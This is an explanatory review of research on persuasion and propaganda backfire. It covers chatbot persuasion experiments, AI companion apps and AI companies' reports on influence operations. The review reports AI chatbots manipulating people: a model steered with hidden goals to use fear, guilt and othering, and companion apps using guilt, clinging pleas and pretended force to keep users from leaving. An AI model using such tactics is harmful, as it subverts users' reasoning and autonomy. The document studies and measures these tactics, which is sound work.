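In November 2025 the researchers tested three newer models and one from the first experiment. Each argued against the participant's existing view. The increase in the share of people who changed sides ranged from 12 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4 to 19 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures don't measure whether anyone's view hardened, because a person who became more firmly opposed counts the same as one who didn't move. Instructions to use facts made Claude slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

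To find out what the persuasive conversations had in common, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 of them for ten strategies. Urging people to take some action, such as signing a petition, was associated with the most opinion change, and challenging or rebutting the participant with the least. Each extra point on a five-point rating of this argumentative style was associated with about a third of a point less movement towards the chatbot's position on a five-point opinion scale.

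This seems to show that pressing too hard makes a chatbot less persuasive, but the cause could run the other way, since a chatbot has more to rebut when a person refuses to agree. People who moved less towards the chatbot's position also did not necessarily move away from it. Rebuttal is also much milder than the political abuse that Guess and Coppock left for others to test.

### Telling a model to manipulate

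In the experiments so far, researchers asked models to persuade people and largely let the models choose how. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether people change more when a model is told to manipulate them. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how much people change as a result (its efficacy), because they consider an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning harmful even when it fails.

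The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. Everyone first rated their preference from 0 to 100, then received one-sided information in one of three ways.

About a third of the participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro under explicit steering, in which the model had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked with the same model under non-explicit steering, in which it had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or invent information. The remaining participants, the control group, turned over cards with short arguments for one side. The study can therefore compare the chatbot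 with ordinary one-sided reading, but not with reading nothing.

The researchers counted people who began neutral or on the favoured side as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted people who began on the other side as flipping if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages below are calculated from these counts.

| Decision and outcome | One-sided cards | Chatbot, non-explicit steering | Chatbot, explicit steering |
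|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy, both versions of the chatbot did clearly better than the cards, but telling the chatbot to manipulate made no reliable difference. In finance, that instruction helped among people who already leaned towards the favoured fund, but not among those who would have had to switch. In health, the manipulative chatbot did better than the other version on both measures.

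The effects on behaviour were smaller. On policy, 34% of those who read the cards agreed to sign a petition for the favoured side, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked to the two chatbots. Donations hardly differed. In the finance experiments, both chatbots made people more willing to stake a small bonus on their chosen investment. In health, neither chatbot reliably affected people's willingness to pay for the supplement or consult an adviser.

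The results also varied by country. Participants in India, for example, were less likely than those in Britain or the United States to strengthen their views on policy and health, but more likely to act on them. An operator who tested a campaign in one country could therefore misjudge how it would work in another.

In the table's health results, people who talked to the chatbot that had not been told to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards (50% compared with 58%). Because the cards argued for the same side, this means only that the chatbot was less persuasive than the cards, not that it backfired. The health cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users.

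The health chatbot that wasn't told to manipulate people also seemed less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the equivalent policy chatbot. On a five-point scale, participants rated how knowledgeable it seemed at 2.8, compared with 4.3 for the policy chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about medical topics made it stick rigidly to its instructions. The manipulative health chatbot seemed somewhat more knowledgeable and less repetitive than the non-manipulative one, so part of its advantage may have come from better conversation.

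Backfire could have happened in any of these experiments without appearing in the results. Suppose someone rates a policy at 40, talks to a chatbot that supports it, and comes away so irritated that she rates it at 10. She has moved 30 points away from the chatbot's position, but the researchers count her with everyone else who did not flip. These measures can show that manipulation worked less often than expected, but not whether the people it failed to persuade kept their views or moved away.

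### Why more manipulation did not reliably mean more change

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check every chatbot reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics. These included appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, and "othering and maligning" (attributing bad qualities to an out-group or blaming it unfairly). When the chatbot was ordered to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% without such orders.

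This is a big difference over a whole conversation. Participants exchanged at least five messages with the chatbot. If each reply had the same independent chance of containing a tactic, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be

1 − 0.697⁵ ≈ 0.84 with orders to manipulate, and 1 − 0.912⁵ ≈ 0.37 without them.

These figures are rough because replies in the same conversation are not independent. But they make it unlikely that the two groups had similar results just because their conversations were similar.

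A more likely reason is that ordinary one-sided argument caused most of the change. Both chatbots argued for one side and could choose which facts to mention. Hackenburg and colleagues found that supplying apparently relevant claims was a major source of persuasion, and a chatbot can do that without frightening anyone. If the arguments account for most of the change, including a threat or a reproach meant to cause guilt in some replies may not add much.

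The effects of some tactics may also have offset those of others. People were less likely to change their views or act as the chatbot wanted in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Participants' beliefs were more likely to change when it maligned other people or made participants doubt the people and institutions around them. A count of all these tactics would therefore predict little even if each one had an effect.

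The findings on individual tactics are tentative, however. The researchers did not assign tactics at random, and a chatbot may use guilt because its earlier arguments have failed. They also looked at many pairs of tactics and outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the links could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it is worrying, because the tactics associated with more change could harm the people the chatbot maligned or leave participants distrustful of reliable sources.

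Counting errors may also have hidden part of the connection between propensity and efficacy. The model that checked the replies agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but on a harder set with many borderline cases, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Random mistakes of this kind make propensity and efficacy look less related than they are.

The policy experiments also don't rule out a modest benefit from manipulation. The manipulative chatbot flipped 49% of the people who disagreed with it and the other chatbot flipped 46%, but with groups of about 500 people, the true difference could be anywhere from 2 points worse to 10 points better for the manipulative chatbot. The researchers did not count tactics in the finance and health conversations, so it is unclear whether the manipulative chatbot did better there because of the tactics or because of some other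 effect of its instructions.

The policy participants also seem to have noticed little. On a five-point scale, they rated the manipulative chatbot 3.5 for giving a balanced view and the other chatbot 3.7, and they found the two equally helpful. An appeal to fear in a fluent, informative conversation can pass as emphasis. Most participants probably did not experience the chatbot's tactics as crude manipulation, so the experiment shows little about how people respond when they recognise a tactic.

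### Emotional pressure at the moment of leaving

People are more likely to notice a tactic when a chatbot refuses to let them leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied apps that offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. They had a language model pose as a user, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to keep the user with tactics such as guilt, a teasing hint or pretended physical force. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies, so the rate across all 1,200 farewells was about 31%.

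The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people who had spent 15 minutes talking with a chatbot. After each person said goodbye, the chatbot gave a neutral or manipulative reply, and the person could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange of this kind and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. The second column below comes from the live conversations and the third from the people who only read one.

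| Reply to a goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |

Every tactic kept people talking. The hint was the most effective, drawing more than 14 times as many further messages as the neutral farewell. People recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but it did not make them more inclined to abandon the app. People who read the demand, the plea or the pretence of force, however, were much more likely to say that they would stop using the app and warn others about it.

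Curiosity explained much of why the hint worked. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time people spent. Angry people seem to have written back briefly to complain or to correct the chatbot. Of the people who replied after the chatbot pretended to grab them, about a third objected, with messages such as "Are you threatening me?" Many others answered politely but repeated that they wanted to leave. After the experiment, one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other users called the chatbot "clingy" and "whiny".

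The forceful tactics therefore increased engagement but also created source backlash. An influence operation that treats replies as success could make the same mistake as the owner of such an app. If the contractor in the invented coastal town counted every comment under its fake posts as a success, it would be counting comments from residents telling it to go away.

The experiments are less informative about effects over months. Participants who said they would leave the app had read one exchange and were imagining themselves as users. People with a long attachment to a companion might forgive much more. The researchers also did not test whether angry participants changed their minds about any issue. The chatbot's messages were meant to keep people talking rather than to persuade them, and a message can annoy someone into replying without being able to change their vote.

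### What people do when they know it is AI

People who distrust AI might resist a message once they learn that AI wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this by showing people messages about policies that were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. The messages changed people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. This was not because people ignored or doubted the labels, since 94.6% of those who saw one believed it.

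Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people considered arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to AI than when the same arguments were attributed to a human, especially an expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages labelled as AI-written less than messages from human authorities. But a person can judge an argument unpersuasive after it has already affected her. In a third experiment, people who learned that AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent, but thought the advice just as good and were equally willing to use it.

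That combination fits the experiment on political outreach described earlier, in which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people thought less of a campaign that planned to use a chatbot. A stated intention to persuade increased the feeling that the outreach threatened their freedom by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. Using a chatbot increased it by only 0.19 and 0.27. The chatbot did more to make people say that campaigns should not operate this way. People therefore seem to have objected to AI mostly because they thought it improper in politics, while persuasive intent was more likely to provoke reactance.

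Despite the objection, whether the campaign planned to use a human or a chatbot made no reliable difference to how willing people were to take part, in either country. Willingness was low throughout because every participant was imagining contact from a campaign on the other side of an issue they cared about, and this may have left little room for AI to reduce it further. A campaign that looked only at how many people agreed to talk would therefore miss the damage to its reputation.

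People disliked the use of AI even when a campaign aimed only to inform them, and in Britain the loss of goodwill was larger for such a campaign than for one that admitted it aimed to persuade. People who already resent an attempt to change their minds have less goodwill left to lose when they learn that AI will be used to do it. An honest information service could therefore lose more goodwill by disclosing its use of AI than an openly persuasive campaign would.

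These findings show that people dislike the contact, but not whether they resist the message, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants never received one. The label experiment did measure changes in opinion, and knowing that AI was involved made no detectable difference to them. A voter may think a party should be ashamed of using a chatbot and still end up agreeing with some of what the chatbot said.

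Warning people that a source may mislead them does not necessarily protect them either. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people in the United States for an experiment with a ten-question quiz. Some people took the quiz while chatting with a partner, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to steer them towards the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful. They could win a bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders could win one for successfully steering them to the assigned answers.

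Claude persuaded people more often than the human persuaders did, toward both right and wrong answers. When it argued for wrong answers, people's scores and earnings fell. Their suspicion and their financial interest in being right were not enough to cancel its influence.

However, it is easy to mislead people in a quiz. Few people have strong feelings about who first swam the English Channel, so they have little freedom to defend and little cause for reactance. The rules also prohibited web searches, and a general warning does not tell people which hint is false. A voter who hears a suspicious claim about a desalination plant can look it up or ask a neighbour, although she may not do so.

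It could also matter when people learn that AI wrote a message. A label tells them while they are reading, as an honest campaign might. In a covert operation, people usually find out later, if at all, and they also learn that someone deceived them. They may then feel angrier than people who saw a label from the start. But by then some will have forgotten where they first heard the claim, and will have no particular reason to connect it with the operation.

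## Propaganda and censorship in real populations

Outside the laboratory, propagandists want people to vote a certain way, denounce others or stay off the streets, and they may broadcast for years to achieve this. Researchers have measured such outcomes across whole towns and countries, but people there choose what they hear, a problem that experiments avoid. If a nationalist station's listeners vote for nationalists, the station may have persuaded them, or they may have tuned in because they already agreed.

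A natural experiment gets around this by comparing people whose exposure depended on something unrelated to their opinions. For radio and television, exposure often depends on terrain, because a hill can block a signal from one village while the next receives it clearly. Researchers estimate the signal in each place from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between, then compare places with good and poor reception. The comparison is fair only if the places are otherwise alike. To check this, researchers look for differences that the broadcasts could not have caused, such as in how people voted before the station carried any political news.

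### Nazi radio in receptive and unreceptive cities

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) studies German radio, which switched from pro-government to pro-Nazi messages in the early 1930s. Until 1929 the stations mostly offered culture and education. The Weimar government then added political news that favoured itself, while denying airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, he took control of the stations and filled them with Nazi propaganda.

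Radio's effect on the Nazi vote changed direction with the content of the broadcasts. In the September 1930 election, the Nazi vote rose by 0.217 points less for each extra percentage point in a district's predicted rate of radio subscription. The average predicted rate was 18.76%, so without radio the Nazis would have won about 4.1 points more (0.217 × 18.76), or about 22.3% of the vote instead of 18.2%. By March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, radio accounted for an estimated 2.9 points of the party's 43.9%. Both estimates of radio's effect are rough because they extend the pattern to a Germany with no radio sets.

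After that there were no free elections to study, so Adena and colleagues looked at the number of Jews deported from each city before 1942, mostly after denunciations by other Germans, and at antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger had 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

These averages combine opposite effects in different cities. The researchers used attacks on a city's Jewish residents during the Black Death, around 1349, as a sign of long-standing antisemitism. In cities with a medieval pogrom, the effect of Nazi radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no pogrom, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. The researchers suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false thought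 worse of the regime for broadcasting it, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews. The reversal also helps to rule out the explanation that the propaganda only assured people that nobody would punish them for denouncing a neighbour, because that would not have reduced denunciations anywhere.

However, a pogrom six centuries earlier is an indirect measure of what people thought in 1938, and the counts were small, averaging 11.7 deportations and 1.76 letters per city. When the researchers instead ranked places by their 1924 vote for an antisemitic party, propaganda typically had no effect in the least receptive quarter. The evidence that Nazi radio failed to persuade unreceptive listeners is therefore stronger than the evidence that it backfired on them.

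### Broadcasts that crossed a border

*Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) found a similar split in Ukraine. Russian analogue television reached some Ukrainian settlements near the border but not others nearby. The researchers compared votes between these settlements in the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, held soon after Russia annexed Crimea. The broadcasts were most likely to sway people who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. People already hostile to Russia either did not respond or moved away from the broadcasts' position.

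On average, Russian television substantially raised the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates, partly because this region had long favoured them. In a more hostile region, the same programmes might have won Moscow no votes or even lost it some. A survey showed that viewers' attitudes had changed, so the broadcasts did more than bring existing supporters out to vote. Pro-Russian voters and their opponents also ended up further apart.

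Broadcasts sometimes provoke a reaction in an audience they were never meant to reach. Serbian public radio broadcasts to Serbs, but its signal also reaches a part of Croatia that Serbian forces occupied during the war of the 1990s. In *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) used a portable receiver to test reception in the centre of each of 139 Croatian villages. In villages that could receive the signal, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won 2.3 percentage points more of the vote in 2007, compared with a baseline of 7%. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also more common there.

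Croats listened to their former enemy's station. In a small street survey, 78% of those who said they could receive Serbian radio listened at least occasionally, and local media experts thought many tuned in for singers from the Yugoslav era. The researchers estimate that hearing Serbian radio changed the votes of 3% to 4% of those exposed.

Only 16 of the 139 villages had reception, but an analysis of 417 villages using calculated signal strength gave a similar result. Reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect, so the pattern is unlikely to come from some other trait of villages with good reception. The researchers also played recordings to 80 Croatian students. Those who heard Serbian stations mixed in with Croatian ones became more hostile to Serbs than those who heard only Croatian stations. The nationalistic public stations had a larger effect than a more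 neutral private one.

The broadcasters were probably not trying to persuade Croats of anything, so this is not quite backfire. But propaganda that rallies one side can provoke the other if both can hear it, and measuring a campaign's results only among its intended audience will miss that reaction.

### Losing the argument and keeping control

A government can also benefit from propaganda that makes people think worse of it. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang used a randomised experiment to study real examples of crude, heavy-handed messages from the Chinese state. In April 2016, Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese website for online piecework. One group saw a poem that idolised Xi Jinping, with a photograph of a slogan declaring state television's absolute loyalty. A second group read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's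 demand that the media be loyal to the Party. A third read a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with a widely ridiculed New Year gala. A control group saw nothing.

Participants then answered questions about China and its government, and Huang combined their answers into an index with a range of five points. Participants also rated their willingness to join a protest, on a scale that runs here from 0 to 1. The table shows how far each group differed from the control group.

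| Message | Opinion of China and its government | Willingness to protest |
|---|---|---|
| Poem and photograph | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| Editorial attack | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Gala report | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.06 |
| All three combined | −0.19 | −0.07 |

The effects were small, with a combined fall in opinion of about 4% of the index's range. Willingness to protest fell along with opinion, although people who dislike a government more might be expected to protest more. No subgroup that Huang examined became more favourable to the state, not even people who had said beforehand that China needs a strong government.

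Huang argues that hard propaganda demonstrates power. A government that airs the same unconvincing news programme nationwide at seven every evening shows that it controls the broadcasters, and viewers can see that nobody openly objects. Joining a protest is dangerous if it fails, so people consider how strong the state is and how many others will come, as well as whether they are angry. The gala report, for example, seems to have made people slightly less willing to protest without clearly lowering their opinion of the government.

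Participants may instead have been afraid to admit that they would protest. However, the survey was anonymous, ran on an American website and used a familiar code phrase for protest, "collective walk". The people who became less willing to protest had also just criticised the government more, which doesn't suggest a general fear of answering. A larger limitation is that participants answered minutes after the message and reported only what they intended to do.

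Unconvincing propaganda can help its sponsor in ways other than demonstrating power. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, list several from earlier research, including capturing attention, stirring up nationalism and what they call presumed influence, where people act on a belief that propaganda has affected others. For example, a woman who thinks the evening news has convinced her neighbours may keep quiet even if they all privately laughed at it.

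Intimidation works only if the audience knows who is behind the message and fears them. The contractor in the invented coastal town gains nothing from being caught in a clumsy lie, because residents have no reason to fear a tanker firm. A covert foreign operation usually can't intimidate people either, at least until someone exposes it. A government's crude propaganda can therefore intimidate people at home in a way that crude posts from fake accounts abroad cannot.

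Hard propaganda can lose some of its deterrent effect even at home. In late 2022, soon after street protests, China abandoned the strict COVID policy that state media had spent years defending. *Twisted Tongue* (2025) reports that hard propaganda in favour of reopening strengthened people's belief that the protests were righteous, which made it less effective at deterring protest. Softer messages that were inconsistent with earlier ones lowered people's opinion of how the government had handled COVID. People could notice the change without an opposition newspaper because they could remember what the government had told them before.

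### Censorship that people notice

Governments also try to control opinion by removing information, and suddenly blocking it can create a natural experiment. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) counted people who posted on Instagram from mainland China. In their sample, the daily number fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53% of users kept posting despite the block.

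They did this with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through a computer abroad. The day after the block, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. A VPN opens every blocked site, so people who had only wanted to keep using Instagram also joined Twitter and Facebook, read banned political pages on Wikipedia and followed Chinese activists. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600% on the day of the block, according to a summary of the research by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship.

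Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect: users who wanted to continue their Instagram habit came across other information that the government had been hiding for years. It differs from the Streisand effect because Instagram itself did not become more popular, and users did not need to be angry or curious about the censorship.

The block still cut off nearly half of Instagram's users, and the older blocks had worked well. Before September 2014, about 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter each day, compared with about 1.7% in Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked. In an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Roberts says that visible censorship can set off the Streisand effect. Friction, which makes a page slightly harder to reach, and flooding, which buries it under other content, rely on people being too impatient to look further.

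In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) identified 36 well-known Saudis with active Twitter accounts whom the government had imprisoned over their online activity between 2010 and early 2017. Those who were later released tweeted less than before their arrest and criticised the state less. On a scale from −1 to 1, their tweets about the regime averaged −0.7 in the month before arrest and 0.15 in the month after release. Over the following year the average became negative again, but less so than before their arrest.

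Critics similar to those arrested continued to speak out. Searches for the prisoners' names jumped but soon returned to normal. The prisoners' tweets averaged 60 retweets each in the year after their release, compared with 13 in the year before their arrest. People who had previously replied to them or shared their posts became more critical of the regime on average, although this change was not consistently significant.

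The government did not choose whom to arrest or when at random, which makes the backlash harder to interpret. Mentions of the critics had already started to rise about ten days before the arrests, so some of the extra attention might have come anyway. The evidence that prison silenced the critics is stronger than the evidence that it angered their followers, and silencing the critics may have been the government's main goal.

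Pan and Siegel expected backlash mainly where arrests do not change how other people judge their own risk. Saudi Arabia may no longer meet that condition. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* reports prison sentences of several decades for social media posts and a death sentence for one user's online activity.

### When propaganda has no measurable effect

Many campaigns may not change anyone's views in either direction. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Russian operators posted on social media through fake accounts. Eady and colleagues found no significant link between exposure to these posts and later changes in people's attitudes, political polarisation or voting. In *From Panic to Policy* (2024), Wilde uses their study to argue that people fear foreign propaganda more than the evidence warrants.

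This null result is evidence against backfire as well as persuasion, but it does not prove that the operation achieved nothing. Twitter users largely choose whom to follow, so people who saw more Russian posts may have differed from those who saw fewer. The study also did not examine the emails that Russian intelligence officers stole from Democrats and leaked, which reached voters through ordinary news coverage.

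Wilde points out that Americans have feared propaganda before. After the First World War, many scholars thought the media could inject ideas into the public almost at will, but later research undermined that view. The American military has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere, with mixed results. Wilde argues that if researchers can't work out how media change people, foreign governments probably can't either, and that overestimating propaganda may damage trust in democracy.

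That argument goes too far if it means that foreign governments cannot persuade people. An operator can try several messages and keep the one that works best without knowing why it works. The broadcasts in Germany and Ukraine changed votes, and Wilde acknowledges historical research suggesting that covertly spread scandals may affect elections. Results for broadcasts and fake accounts may differ partly because a radio station could fill a household's evenings for weeks or years, while posts from a fake account compete with everything else in a feed. Wilde's essay also appeared before the large experiments in which chatbots changed people's opinions.

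### From broadcasts to private conversations

Across these studies, audiences were most likely to resist or turn away when they were already hostile, knew who was speaking and had other information to compare with the message. Prior hostility recurs most clearly, but it can mean hostility to the message or to its source. Ukrainian opponents of Russia disliked both the broadcasts' message and the country that sent it. In the chatbot experiments, people who disagreed with a position moved towards it more than anyone else, perhaps because they did not dislike the chatbot. If backfire comes more from dislike of the source than from disagreement with the claim, experiments with a neutral source will find less backfire than a hostile state's television station produces.

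A covert operator can avoid that dislike by posing as a neighbour, as the contractor in the coastal town did. Governments that speak openly can also become harder to recognise. Zhang and Liu describe a shift towards films, music and games that carry political messages, and say little is known about how well these persuade. Studies of hard propaganda and state broadcasters therefore probably overstate how often disguised propaganda backfires when nobody exposes the disguise.

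Propaganda can fail without backfiring when people have other information. In Russia's parliamentary elections of 1999, only one national television channel was independent of the government. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, found that the channel cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. Propaganda can also fail without a rival broadcaster. Nazi propaganda seems to have backfired in some German cities after the regime had closed independent newspapers. People there may have judged it by what they knew of their own Jewish neighbours.

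People now get news from many more places. Re: Russia, which publishes analysis of Russian society, reports that the share of Russians who named television among their main news sources fell from 87% in the mid-2010s to 63–65% in 2020–21. But other sources help only if people consult them, and someone who asks a chatbot may accept its answer without looking anywhere else.

Private conversation also lets an operator choose who hears the message. Serbian broadcasters could not keep Croats from listening to their radio programs, but an operator using AI can send angry material to supporters and milder material to opponents, or leave opponents out. Backlash from people who overhear would then be less common, except when screenshots leak.

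Researchers would find the effects of manipulation through AI conversations harder to measure than those of radio and television propaganda. They could study broadcasts because everyone within reach of a transmitter could receive the same programme, and maps showed where those people lived. No such map exists for millions of separate conversations, and only the company that holds the records may be able to compare people who received a message with people who did not.

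## What reports on AI-assisted influence operations show

Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports on influence operators who used their models, based on the companies' records of chatbot conversations. The reports describe in detail how the operators worked and how far their content spread, but contain almost nothing on whether it changed anyone's mind.

### How an AI company finds an operation

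A social media platform usually notices an influence operation only after its posts are circulating. An AI company may notice it earlier, when someone asks a model to plan a campaign or write 50 tweets that sound like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine such operations. Anthropic found several through its own monitoring and others through tips. OpenAI sent a tip about an operator in Kenya, and All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, sent one about a radio station in the Central African Republic.

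Investigators then search the internet for what the model wrote. If they find the same wording or a rare hashtag on a public page, they can connect the operator to real accounts and record when those accounts opened, how many followers they have and how many people saw each post. They also look for coordination. Anthropic's investigators, for example, noticed that a network of supposedly independent news sites had published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The company bans the accounts and shares its findings with other companies.

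Some people who work on influence operations ask a chatbot to help write progress reports for their bosses. These reports can reveal targets and tactics that no outsider would have found, but the people who write them want to look successful. In one Russian case, OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer see an operation directly once the content is live. It then relies on public counts, other companies' data and outside researchers. It also sees only what passes through its own models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used other companies' AI tools to make its videos.

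### What the Breakout Scale records

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo created in 2020 and brought into regular use at OpenAI after joining. The scale's six categories describe how far an operation's content has spread from the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | Tweets praising Kenya's energy minister |
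| 2 | It appears on several platforms but stays within the operation's own accounts, or reaches several communities on one platform | A French agency's network of fake news sites |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Posts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | Articles by invented journalists, written for an Iranian operation |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people spread it further | A Russian hoax about schools in Peru |
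| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | None of OpenAI's cases up to October 2026 |

An operation can receive a high rating with a small audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles, so OpenAI put it at the low end of Category 4. OpenAI placed an operation linked to Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, in the lower Category 3 because no mainstream outlet seemed to have repeated the operation's content.

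The scale also does not measure attitudes. Suppose one forged letter convinces voters that a minister is corrupt, and another is so obviously false that voters feel sorry for the minister. If newspapers and politicians give both letters the same attention, both could receive the same rating, although the second backfired. A government that imposed sanctions on the sponsor of a clumsy operation might even raise the operation's rating to Category 6.

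Low ratings are just as hard to interpret, because they suggest that an operation had little effect on the population as a whole but don't show how it affected the few people it reached. For example, a post that 40 people see and 10 believe is very persuasive, but it would stay in Category 1.

### Why an audience matters more than the text

One of the best-documented failures is a Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister in October 2025. That month, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting her after she had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included posting negative comments, accusing her of far-right sympathies and sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what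 was clearly the same campaign, which seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

OpenAI's investigators searched for a Japanese hashtag mentioned in the report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found it on memes and videos across several platforms. These had almost no audience. By late November, the most popular of three videos on one YouTube channel had four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing art, had 108. Most of the tweets they found had no likes, replies or shares. OpenAI probably missed some of the campaign, since the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

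The same user said that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. The user's reports also described harassment that had driven some Chinese dissidents to post less or give up, an effect that a count of shares would not capture.

The anti-Takaichi campaign probably failed because few people saw it, not because viewers resisted it. Most of the theories of backfire described earlier require people to see the content, since a person can't resent pressure from a video she never watched or notice how weak its arguments are. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also reports no meaningful breakout for a Chinese-linked campaign about American data centres.

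The Rybar case gives a rough idea of how much a tweet's audience depends on the account that posts it. Someone linked to the network used a single prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. The least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Since all the tweets came from one prompt, OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write them.

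This is a sensible conclusion, but six tweets are too few to confirm it. The tweets differed in wording and weren't randomly assigned to accounts. The top account had roughly 700 times as many followers as the bottom one but about 2,600 times as many views, so something besides follower count may have helped. Even so, an operator with only small accounts would have gained little from a better-written tweet.

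Anthropic found that a digital advertising agency in France had used its model, Claude, to run about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching account on X. More than 250 other accounts commented on the sites' articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement from real people, and it rated the network Category 2.

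Russian state media, by contrast, already had audiences. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users wrote or edited material for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into articles in Russian. Some of the text Claude wrote for another user aired. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help produce daily content for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group. Anthropic put that operation in Category 4 and found that content reached the widest real audiences where state media distributed it.

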